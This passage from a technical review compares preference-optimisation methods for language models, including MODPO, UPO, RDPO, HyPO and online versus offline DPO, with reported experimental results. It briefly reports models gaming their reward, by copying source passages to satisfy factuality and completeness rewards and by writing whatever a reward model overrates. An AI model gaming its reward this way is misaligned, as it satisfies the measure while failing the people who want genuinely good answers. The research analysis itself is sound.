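Geng and colleagues grouped their 21 Qwen datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and took the best result in each group. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave the smallest gain. Once the model writing them was about as good as the student, a better one added little. By contrast, gains from fine-tuning kept growing as the responses improved, but even fine-tuning on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. The Tülu model had already been fine-tuned on strong responses,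 so further imitation may have had less to add.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues gained 10.7 points on AlpacaEval by improving the chosen responses, but much less on MMLU and GSM8K. A gain of 10.7 points on one of eleven benchmarks raises their average by about one point, so a large effect on the style and helpfulness of chat responses can almost disappear in a broad average of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

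But this doesn't explain everything, because the weak pairs did well on AlpacaEval too. Training on pairs with Qwen 3B's responses as chosen and Qwen 1.5B's as rejected raised the Tülu model's win rate from 12.2% to 36.1%. The same model reached 32.8% with the original data, which had better chosen responses, and 36.5% with Pan and colleagues' best UltraFeedback dataset. Geng and colleagues had up to six times as many pairs, so quantity may have made up for quality. When the 1.5B model's responses were the chosen ones, the win rate reached only 15.8%, despite an equally large pool of prompts.

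## Adding reward terms that the preference data do not contain

Preference pairs can teach a model only what tends to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, whether those responses are strong or weak. The designer of a chatbot for schools might also want answers that a ten-year-old can read, which the labellers may never have considered. The designer could add an auxiliary reward, a function of their choice that scores each response. This function brings in information from outside the preference data, unlike the auxiliary variables in AuxDPO, which training adjusts to fit the labels.

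### Goals that the labels miss or oppose

*Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) uses reading level and safety as examples. A short program can estimate a text's reading level and an existing classifier can score its toxicity, so neither goal needs new labels. Both would be hard to learn from the three public preference datasets the paper uses. The classifier marked fewer than 5% of the responses as unsafe. The chosen response was less safe than the rejected one in 22.2% of pairs, and harder to read in 54.1%. Ordinary DPO on these data raised the average reading level of five models' responses from US school grade 7.6 to 8.7.

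*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) studies such disagreements between a pair's label and a separate score for length or safety, and calls their effect on training "constraint drift". *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measures how often two objectives rank the responses in a pair differently. This requires no training, so designers can look for the problem in advance.

Collecting separate preference labels for each goal doesn't remove the conflict between the goals. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) tested "DPO soups", which train one model per goal and then average the models' weights. Results got worse for every goal as the share of conflicting pairs rose. At 90% conflict, the averaged models were hardly better than the model before preference training.

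### Putting the reward in the margin

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add the second goal inside the DPO loss. Their method is MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimisation). Suppose the policy should maximise r_pref + αR, where r_pref is the reward behind the labels, R is the auxiliary reward and α is its weight. By the derivation of DPO, the best policy's implicit reward equals this sum, apart from a constant that cancels within a pair. The labels reflect only r_pref, so MODPO subtracts the designer's part before comparing the policy with the labels:

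loss = −log σ( [ r_c − r_r ] − α[ R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) ] )

As before, r_c and r_r are the implicit rewards. Zhou and colleagues use weights that add up to one, which is equivalent after rescaling β.

For example, if 80% of labellers prefer response A to response B, r_pref is higher for A by log 4, or 1.39. If αR is higher for B by 2, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit reward is higher for B by 0.61. The policy then shifts towards B, although most labellers preferred A.

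Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 10,000-example subset of BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They simulated the labels with two known reward models so that they could measure the true rewards. MODPO's trade-offs between the two goals were at least as good as those of RLHF with a weighted sum of reward models, and better than those of DPO soups or of DPO on both sets of labels. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. MODPO also did better than RLHF at answering questions from a supplied passage, with auxiliary rewards for relevance, factuality or completeness. However, that experiment used the same reward models for training and evaluation.

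### Whether the gradient disappears

Badrinath and colleagues argue that MODPO breaks down when the auxiliary reward contradicts the label. For a single labelled pair, a gradient step raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one with a weight proportional to

σ( α[ R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r) ] − [ r_c − r_r ] )

This weight is never negative, so the step favours the chosen response even if the auxiliary reward is much higher for the rejected one. As the auxiliary reward's margin for the rejected response grows, the weight approaches zero and the pair has almost no effect on the model.

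That is correct for one pair with one label, but not when the data contain both orderings. Suppose αR favours B by 5. Pairs labelled "A is better" then start with a weight of 0.007, and pairs labelled "B is better" with 0.993. The table shows the average push on the policy and where training would end.

| Labels favouring A | Net push at the start | Implicit reward margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
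| 100% | 0.007 towards A | No minimum; the margin in A's favour keeps growing |
| 80% | 0.193 towards B | 3.6 in favour of B |
| 50% | 0.493 towards B | 5.0 in favour of B |

The minority's labels can move the policy because the weight on the majority's labels shrinks toward zero. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) points out that opposite labels on a pair can offset each other in ordinary DPO, which harms minority preferences. In MODPO, evenly split labels cancel in the same way, and the policy learns exactly the auxiliary reward.

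Zhou and colleagues label the pairs at random when they have auxiliary rewards but no preference labels, so that only the auxiliary rewards steer the model. In one experiment, they trained models on random labels with rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the models again achieved better trade-offs than RLHF.

Most real datasets label each pair only once, so the opposite orderings must come from similar pairs, and the model has to generalise between them. For reading level, the data used by Badrinath and colleagues seem suitable, because the chosen response was at least as easy to read as the rejected one in 45.9% of pairs. The objection is stronger when labellers nearly always choose the response that does worse on the added goal. If they chose the ruder answer every time, MODPO could slow the model's drift towards rudeness but not reverse it.

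Vanishing weights also probably do not explain MODPO's poor results in the experiments by Badrinath and colleagues. Their auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1, so with α at 0.5, the value they use for their own method, a contradiction can lower a pair's starting weight from 0.5 to no less than 0.38. Two other explanations they suggest seem more plausible: the scarcity of unsafe responses, and Zhou and colleagues' use of reward models trained on annotations of the same dataset.

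### How many comparisons a ranking needs

They also argue that binary pairs require more data than scores do. Putting n responses in order takes about log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is 22 for ten responses and about 8,500 for a thousand, while scoring them takes only n scores. A fixed dataset needs even more comparisons, because the sorting bound assumes that each comparison can depend on earlier results. If two neighbours in the ranking are never compared, their order remains unknown.

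But the count assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses. In the three-response example with shared features, labels on one pair were enough to rank a response that nobody had compared. Scores also have this advantage only if the designer already has a function that computes them correctly, and that function could also label any number of pairs. So the argument shows the value of having a reward function more than a defect of pairs. It also gives no reason to prefer unified preference optimisation (UPO), the alternative that Badrinath and colleagues propose, over MODPO, since both score only the responses in the dataset.

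### Weighting each response by its advantage

UPO has the same goal as MODPO, but it replaces the auxiliary reward with an advantage:

A(x, y) = R(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) is a learned estimate of the auxiliary reward that is typical for prompt x. Subtracting it doesn't change the best policy, because it is the same for every response to the prompt. That policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp( αA(x, y) / β ) · exp( r_pref(x, y) / β )

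The first two factors, rescaled to add up to one, form π_aux, the best policy for the auxiliary reward alone. UPO handles the two goals with separate losses. The preference part uses DPO or KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable and so doesn't need pairs. The auxiliary part pulls the policy towards π_aux by minimising KL( π_aux ‖ π ). Apart from a constant, this divergence is the average of −log π(y | x) over responses from π_aux. Replacing that average with a weighted average over the training responses gives

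loss = preference loss − γ · average of exp( αA(x, y) / β ) · log π(y | x)

where γ sets the strength of the second term. This term is supervised fine-tuning on all the training responses, chosen and rejected, with more weight on those that the auxiliary reward favours. No weight is negative, so even the worst response gets a small push upwards. The rejected response can now receive more weight than the chosen one, which removes the problem with a single contradictory label. The extra computation adds at most 0.4% to the training time.

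Badrinath and colleagues prove that a closely related loss has the joint optimum as its solution, but the proof uses the opposite divergence, KL(π ‖ π_aux), which would require samples from the policy. UPO's own loss can have a different solution. In the example with an 80% preference for A and an αR that favours B by 2, suppose β is 1 and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The preference loss alone would give A a probability of 0.80, and π_aux gives it 0.12. The joint optimum multiplies the two sets of odds and gives 0.35, whereas UPO with equally weighted losses averages the two probabilities and gives 0.46. A different γ would produce 0.35 here, but the designer would have to find it by trial and error.

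### What the experiments show

Badrinath and colleagues trained five Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The auxiliary reward weighted safety at 0.95 and reading level at 0.05. The reading-level score was highest for text at or below fourth-grade level and zero for text at ninth-grade level or above. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen ones for helpfulness, safety and conciseness. The safety measure is how often a response scored worse than the chosen one in six categories, such as threats and insults, on the riskiest tenth of test prompts. The table gives averages over the five models. DRO-V and offline PPO are reinforcement learning methods that train on stored responses, here with the auxiliary reward included.

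| Method | Preferred to chosen response | Safety violations | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (starting model) | 29.4% | 36.2% | 7.6 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 8.7 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 9.1 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 8.7 |
| DRO-V | 29.6% | 39.2% | 7.7 |
| Offline PPO | 29.4% | 37.1% | 8.3 |
| UPO with KTO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 7.5 |

UPO looks much better than KTO, its base method, but the starting model is a more informative baseline because KTO made reading level and safety worse. Compared with the starting model, UPO left reading level about the same and improved safety by 8 points.

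The weights help to explain the difference. Badrinath and colleagues set α/β to 5, so a perfectly safe response counts up to 116 times (e^4.75) as much as a clearly unsafe one, while the easiest text counts only 1.28 times (e^0.25) as much as the hardest. Most of the improvement in reading level over KTO therefore probably comes from the extra supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the model close to the style of the dataset. A heavier weight does seem to have some effect, because the 13-billion-parameter Llama model wrote at grade 7.0 when reading level was the only auxiliary goal, compared with 7.6 before preference training and 9.2 with KTO.

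A test with random rewards supports this reading. Badrinath and colleagues replaced the auxiliary reward with random numbers, and GPT-4 preferred the 13-billion-parameter model's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 47.4% of the time, compared with 44% to 45% with the real reward and 41.8% with KTO alone. These differences are within the margin of error, and they give no reason to credit the auxiliary reward with the gain in overall quality. Measuring safety and reading level in the random-reward model would have shown how much of the gains on those two measures came from fine-tuning alone.

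KTO's disadvantage also depends on the judge. On the Pythia models, DPO and KTO typically wrote responses more than five times as long as the chosen ones, and the instructions to GPT-4 penalised unnecessary length. With these instructions, UPO built on DPO beat ordinary DPO by 45.1% to 36.1% on the larger Llama model. With AlpacaEval's instructions, ordinary DPO won by 58.1% to 48.9%. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's bias towards longer responses. This is plausible, because length and win rate had a correlation of 0.90 across their models.

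The DPO-based version of UPO can be compared directly with MODPO because both use the same preference loss. On the same Llama model, UPO had a violation rate of 27.0% and MODPO had one of 46.8%. Badrinath and colleagues did not test methods that generate new responses during training, which they estimated would take almost a month on their hardware.

### New goals for the same responses

An auxiliary reward adds a goal to training, but if training computes it only on stored responses, it adds no new responses to learn from. For example, the food website's labellers judged recipes only for clarity, but its designer could add a reward for using less salt. If half the stored recipes contain a tablespoon of salt and the other half contain a pinch, both MODPO and UPO can use that reward to favour the pinch.

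If every stored recipe contains a tablespoon of salt, the reward is the same for both recipes in each pair, and MODPO reduces to DPO. UPO may do worse. Once V has learned the typical reward, every recipe has an advantage of zero and a weight of one, so the fine-tuning term trains the model to over-salt like the dataset. The same would happen for a prompt whose stored answers are all equally unsafe. The model could learn to use a pinch only if training scored newly sampled recipes, or if it generalised from other dishes in which the amount of salt varied.

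The available guarantees have the same limit. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, study RDPO, which puts the same kind of margin into DPO. Its extra reward measures the same quality as the labels, by recording how much better the chosen response is. They prove that the RDPO policy falls short of the best one by at most

constant × √( C_max × min( DPO's error, rating error ) )

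where C_max is the coverage constant of the worst-covered policy. Good ratings can make the error much smaller, because DPO's own error bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. But poor coverage still multiplies whatever error is left.

RDPO was the best of nine methods in three of six comparisons. Some of its advantage over DPO may come simply from a smaller effective β. When the ratings are accurate, RDPO counts the same reward twice, which at the experiments' settings has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β from 0.1 to 0.05. Running DPO with β = 0.05 would show how much of the advantage this explains.

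### Asking for a target score

Designers can also put the score into the prompt. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns each preference pair into two. If the chosen response has a score of 9 and the rejected one a score of 8, the prompt in the first new pair includes a request for a score of 9, and the chosen response remains the preferred one. The prompt in the second includes a request for a score of 8, and the preference is reversed. The model learns what distinguishes the two levels without learning to avoid a good response that was rejected. After training, designers add a request for a score of 10 to the user's prompt.

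The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 49.2% |
| Original pairs | 21.5% | 50.7% |
| Reward-augmented pairs | 31.2% | 59.3% |
| Reward-augmented pairs, half the prompts | 29.6% | 53.1% |

The third and fourth rows suggest that the gain does not come mainly from the larger number of pairs. The score requested in the prompt also matters. The Qwen model's win rate fell to 28.7% when the prompt asked for a score of 8, and to 25.6% when it asked for a 6. On six academic benchmarks, the gains over ordinary DPO were small, averaging at most about one point, and one of the five models did slightly worse.

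Another test suggests that the scores need not come from outside the preference data. Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with ordinary DPO, used its implicit reward to score the same pairs, and trained again from the start on the augmented data. The win rate was 32.6%, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores. The original labels were the only source of information about quality in that run, so most of the benefit seems to come from making better use of the pairs. This helps overcome a weakness of DPO, but it would not teach the model a goal that the labels leave out.

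Badrinath and colleagues tried a version with their own auxiliary reward. They added each response's score to the prompt and requested the maximum score at test time. Safety and reading level stayed about the same as with DPO. They attribute this to the scarcity of unsafe responses and to the many pairs in which the chosen response was less safe or less readable. The method also appears to have lacked the reversed pairs. Without them, the chosen response is preferred whatever score the prompt requests, so training does little to make the model use the score.

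### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics, code and precise instructions, a program can often check whether a response is correct. This verifiable reward can be added to DPO through the margin or the weights, but the simplest way is to use it to label the pairs, with a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. The designer's goal is then part of the preference data. Prompts whose responses all pass or all fail provide no pairs.

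*OffSeeker* (2026) does this with a language-model judge instead of a program, to train an agent for research tasks. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the judge scores them for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs for DPO. Converting the scores into preference labels discards how far apart they were, which a margin could restore.

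Another approach is to use the verifier in a separate stage. *STAIF* (2026), on training models to follow complex instructions in stages, describes DPO alongside reinforcement learning with a fixed checking program, and Apertus 1.5 also combines the two. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has the advantage of optimising the reward directly, whereas a fall in the DPO loss does not guarantee any particular rise in the expected reward. But DPO can learn from responses by any model, including correct solutions that the model in training would rarely find.

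### Errors and exploitation

An auxiliary reward can introduce errors that the labels do not contain. Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in 10% or 30% of UltraFeedback pairs. RDPO deteriorated quickly when the ratings were given a large weight, and hardly at all when the weight was a quarter as large. They prove that there is always a weight at which RDPO's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's, but choosing it requires knowing how accurate the ratings are. In practice they tried five values on one model and reused the best for two others. Choosing the weight would be harder if the designer's goal were absent from the labels, because a reward that disagreed with them could be either wrong or working as intended.

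With UPO's exponential weights, some classifier errors have large effects. Suppose 5% of the stored responses are unsafe. If the classifier is perfect and safe responses get 116 times the weight of unsafe ones, reweighting lowers the unsafe share to 0.05%. If the classifier misses one unsafe response in ten, the share is 0.56%, nearly all of it missed responses. A larger α would not help, because the missed responses have the same high score as the safe ones.

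A reward can also be accurate about what it measures and still miss what the designer wants. The safety classifier covers toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexually explicit material. A calm explanation of how to inject heroin contains none of these, and KTO gave that kind of answer in one of the paper's examples. UPO's answer was better, but the reported safety rates cannot show how general this improvement is, because the same classifier supplied the training reward and the test score.

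Zhou and colleagues found that when factuality or completeness had a large weight, some models exploited the reward by copying passages from the supplied text instead of answering in their own words. Copying satisfies both rewards because it avoids invented facts and leaves little out. For this reason, they replaced completeness with the human preference labels as a goal in one experiment.

Computing the reward only on stored responses gives a policy fewer chances to exploit it than in RLHF, which also scores new responses. This protection is incomplete, since MODPO never scored the trained model's own answers during training, yet the model still learned to copy. Stored answers that stayed close to the passage presumably scored well, and the model exaggerated that tendency, much as the model in the bold-heading experiment kept adding headings.

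## Sampling new responses during training

If every stored recipe contains a tablespoon of salt, the model cannot learn to use a pinch from rewards computed on those recipes. Letting the model write new recipes during training removes this obstacle, because some may contain a pinch. Whether the model learns to prefer those recipes depends on who judges them.

### What fresh samples can add

Engineers can use new samples without labels to see what the model currently writes and how far it has moved from the reference policy, but not to learn which responses are good. For example, they could find that the food website's model has started to recommend two tablespoons of salt, but the samples alone wouldn't show that this is too much.

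A reward model or another automatic judge can label the samples. If the reward model was trained only on the original pairs, its labels contain no new evidence about what people prefer. On the food website, it would rank new recipes by clarity because the original labellers did. A judge based on other information, such as a program that checks answers or a reward model trained on other comparisons, adds that information but also its own errors.

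People can also compare the new samples. Their comparisons add information about the responses the model now gives, where mistakes in the reward matter most. Human comparison is the slowest and most expensive option. In every experiment below that includes labels for new samples, those labels come from a model or a program instead of people.

### Unlabelled samples to limit drift

DPO controls the distance from the reference policy only through the two responses in each pair. That is why Song and colleagues could construct a policy that fits the labels perfectly and still gives much of its probability to a response nobody compared. Their remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a penalty estimated from the model's own samples:

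loss = DPO loss + λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The penalty replaces the limit on KL divergence that RLHF gets from bounded rewards. Song and colleagues look for the policy with the lowest DPO loss within such a limit, and use the standard method for constrained problems to turn the limit into a penalty with weight λ. In practice, engineers have to tune λ by trial and error.

At each step, the model writes responses to prompts from the dataset. The gradient of the penalty is the average over these samples of

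log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] · ∇ log π(y | x)

so training pushes a response down if it has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, and pushes harder the larger the change. This requires no labels and no reward model.

In the earlier counterexample, the reference policy gives the third response a probability of one in a million. The DPO loss is the same for this policy as for one that gives the response a probability of 63%. The second policy has a KL divergence of about 8 from the reference policy, and HyPO penalises this divergence, so it favours the reference policy. The penalty would be the same if the third response were excellent, so it can also discourage useful extrapolation.

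Song and colleagues tested HyPO in 2024 on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
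| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain is more than five times its standard error for the larger model and about twice for the smaller one. DPO with a larger β might achieve some of the same gain, since it would also keep the policy closer to the reference. HyPO's win rate was still lower than the one another group had reported for PPO.

In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Part of HyPO's advantage therefore comes from avoiding damage to the model, as expected from a penalty that contains no information about response quality.

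### Testing explanations for the online advantage

RLHF and online DPO also label the samples. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) investigated why this helps even when the labels come from a model trained on the same preference pairs.

The researchers used a preference model with 11 billion parameters, instead of human labellers, to relabel four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They then trained a policy with 770 million parameters on these labels, either offline or online. Offline training applied the IPO loss to the relabelled pairs of responses. Online training first fitted a smaller preference model to those pairs, then applied the same loss to pairs of the policy's latest responses, labelled by the smaller model. The large model also judged the results,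 so the researchers could measure them against the true preferences behind the labels.

Both methods eventually overoptimised. Their win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The researchers had tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap. They tested five other explanations.

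| Possible reason for the advantage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Save all pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on chat |
| Online data contain better responses | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The preference model ranks responses more accurately | Compare policies' ranking accuracy with their win rates | Little correlation |
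| The loss pushes rejected responses down | Fine-tune on the winning response only | Gap remains, except on chat |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | Gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so the shuffled run differs from the online run only in when the policy sees each pair. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did. A pair's value therefore seems to depend on whether its responses resemble what the policy currently writes. Coverage alone is also not enough, since the shuffled data include responses from every stage of the successful run.

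With fine-tuning on winners, however, shuffled data did about as well as online training, so the timing matters more for a loss that also lowers the probability of losing responses. A plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the model often gives corrects a mistake it actually makes, whereas doing so for one it never gives mainly affects other responses through shared weights. With the IPO loss, the probability of the stored winning responses fell under both online and offline training, but it fell more under offline training.

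Tang and colleagues found that pairs from the final online policy helped little. This surprised them because they expected offline training to improve on whatever policy wrote the data. But the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference policy by a reward factor and does not include the source of the pairs. Comparisons between two excellent responses also show little about what makes an ordinary response bad. Melikidze and colleagues found the same weakness in pairs of strong responses.

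A final test varied where the two responses in each pair came from. Offline training worked better when at least one came from the starting model. Pairing responses from an early and a late online policy did not help, even though the responses differed greatly in quality. Tang and colleagues suggest that a response from the starting model makes a pair more on-policy at the beginning of training, which allows at least a solid first improvement.

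### When good responses are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, asked when fresh samples help enough to justify generating them. They expected this to depend on how often the reference policy already gives good responses, and tested the idea with artificial rewards based on length.

In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the reference policy rarely produced the best ones. PPO produced shorter responses and learned faster when it replaced its samples more often. In another task, the best responses were of average length for the dataset, and how often PPO sampled made almost no difference. Fresh samples helped most when shorter was better and most of the preference data was artificially shortened responses, which the reference policy rarely produced.

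The same study also compared methods that lower the probability of bad responses with methods that only raise the probability of good ones. Lowering the probability of bad responses helped in the same tasks as sampling new responses, and doing both helped more than doing either alone. DPO on the model's own samples, labelled by a reward model, beat offline DPO, PPO and on-policy fine-tuning when good responses were rare, but all the methods did about equally well when good responses were common.

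A model does not always need new samples for every update. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO could take eight gradient steps on the same samples with little loss in performance. PPO excludes samples whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. Fine-tuning on the best samples worked better with two steps per batch but got worse with many more, because the model kept returning to its old responses.

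These results explain some of the disagreement about whether online training is necessary. The reference policy's usual answers may already include enough examples to teach a model a different tone. But for a difficult proof, useful responses may be so rare that the model has to work towards them over several rounds of sampling and training.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In the more recent *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin and colleagues varied how often training refreshes the samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program judged the responses, and on ordinary user requests, where an existing reward model judged them. Offline DPO used only samples from the original model. Every few steps, semi-online DPO updated the copy of the model that generated the samples. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested group relative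 policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Update of the sampling model | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
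| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Within each task, every method used the same source of labels, so a better judge cannot explain the gap between offline and online DPO. Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO, which agrees with the finding that light shuffling is harmless. Semi-online DPO is also much easier to run, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

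The gap was about 5 points in mathematics and 30 on AlpacaEval. Part of the larger gap may reflect preferences that the reward model shares with the AlpacaEval judge. This risk does not arise when a program checks answers.

The advantage also varies with the task and model size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K problems, using pairs of the model's own answers for DPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on GSM8K with a version of GRPO and 49.1% with DPO. On MATH, which has harder problems, all five methods compared scored within about half a point of each other. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better on GSM8K with DPO, scoring 34.0% compared with 32.5%.

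Sampling did not always work either. Two other versions of GRPO did worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, and one fell to 5.2%, below the untrained model's 31.2%. Li did not run online methods on the larger models, where the ranking of the offline methods reversed, so the study doesn't show whether the online advantage grows or disappears with size.

In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO did better than online DPO on Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the average score of the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM by about 0.6, while online DPO changed it by no more than 0.2. *CroCo* attributes the weaker online result to a feedback loop in which the model learns to write whatever an external reward model overrates. Offline training gives the model fewer opportunities to do this because the reward model scores a fixed set of responses.

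That explanation is plausible, but it cannot hold in general, since Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and found large gains. The Danish experiment tested one model, and the difference was small. Still, it suggests that the usefulness of new samples depends on how reliably they are judged, and a reward model may be less reliable in Danish than in English.

### How coverage improves from round to round

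Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a theoretical reason for sampling in rounds. Each round of on-policy training changes the policy that generates the next batch, so coverage can change during training, whereas earlier theory treated it as a fixed property of the data. If the new policy is closer to the best one, its samples cover the best policy's responses better, and the next estimate of the reward is more accurate for those responses.

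Their analysis assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the policy can express the best solution. In each round, the current policy writes n pairs, labellers compare them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch, always with the original model as the reference policy. If r is the distance between the current policy's weights and the best ones, then with high probability

(new distance)² ≤ constant × C(r) / n

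Here C(r) measures how poorly, in the worst case, a policy at distance r covers the best policy. It falls towards 1 as r approaches zero, so a smaller distance improves coverage, which reduces the distance further.

The table shows the bound on the distance if the constant is 1, the initial distance is 3 and C(r) is e^(2r), the highest value the theory allows. In the last column, the original policy generates all the pairs, and their number grows by 1,000 per round.

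| Round | 40 new pairs per round | 50 new pairs per round | 1,000 new pairs per round | Same total as 1,000 per round, original policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.84 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.42 | 0.060 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.59 | 0.034 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.033 | 0.32 |

With 40 pairs, the first batch is too small to guarantee any progress, so the bound never improves. The threshold here is about 45 pairs, above which progress can be slow at first and then accelerate. Kim and colleagues prove that with large enough batches, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor set by the size of a single batch.

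They also prove that no method can match this in the worst case if all its pairs come from the original policy. To reach a small distance ε, such a method needs a number of pairs proportional to C(R) / ε², where R is the initial distance. On-policy DPO needs roughly the larger of R² / ε² and C(R) · log(R / ε). Poor initial coverage therefore still increases the number of pairs needed in the early batches, but it no longer multiplies the number needed for every later gain in precision. Under a further condition on C, the best plan is large batches at the start, smaller ones in the middle and a large one at the end.

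The theorem requires labels that follow the true preferences in every round. Kim and colleagues point out that if a different judge provides the labels, training converges to that judge's preferences instead. Their experiments use reward models, so they test whether repeated sampling works in practice but do not test the claim about human labels.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback prompts for three rounds. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over successive rounds, while three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%. But offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, at 57.2% compared with 55.5%, and the two methods were almost equal on MMLU.

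Mixing fixed and fresh samples can remove the dependence on initial coverage. Kim and colleagues design a fixed distribution of prompts and responses that covers every direction of the feature space, then draw half of each batch from it and half from the current policy. In theory, two rounds are enough. But constructing this distribution requires considering every possible response to every prompt, so the method is not yet practical for language models.

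Engineers already combine stored responses with the model's own samples in simpler ways, as Pan and colleagues did in their experiments and Xu and colleagues did for the larger Apertus 1.5 model. That model gave brittle answers after training on its own samples alone, which suggests that stored responses can supply something those samples lack.

### Why samples help when they add no information

In Kim and colleagues' theorem, the learner receives new preference labels in each round. Swamy and colleagues consider the more common case, in which the samples are labelled by a reward model fitted to the original pairs. These labels depend only on the original pairs, the samples and the pretrained model, so they cannot contain new evidence about human preferences. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best policy for that reward model without drawing any samples.

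Sampling still helped in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts from TL;DR, using DPO for both offline and online training to rule out differences between algorithms. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair. Online DPO beat offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps. A round of online DPO also improved a model that had already completed offline DPO, and a second pass over the stored pairs did not explain the gain.

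Swamy and colleagues then tested several possible reasons:

- Better control of drift is not a sufficient explanation, because both methods used the same kind of penalty. HyPO's explicit KL penalty also leaves a gap to fully online methods.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant. But adding new prompts, which nearly tripled the online data, hardly changed the win rate.
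- Reward models might benefit more than policies from varied data. But online DPO still improved the offline model when all the original pairs came from a single policy.
- Reward models do generalise better to new samples, but they were also more accurate on held-out pairs from the original distribution. Better generalisation to unfamiliar responses therefore leaves the underlying difference unexplained.

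Their preferred explanation is that judging can be easier to learn than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while generating one requires knowing the right direction at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn to judge but not to generate. Reinforcement learning can then use the learned judge to find a good generator, searching only among policies that are best for some simple judge. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons equally well but are best only for more complicated judges.

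This resolves the apparent contradiction with information theory. The preference pairs contain the information from the start, but offline DPO does not make full use of it. The new samples help turn what the reward model has learned into a better policy, but generating and using them takes more computation.

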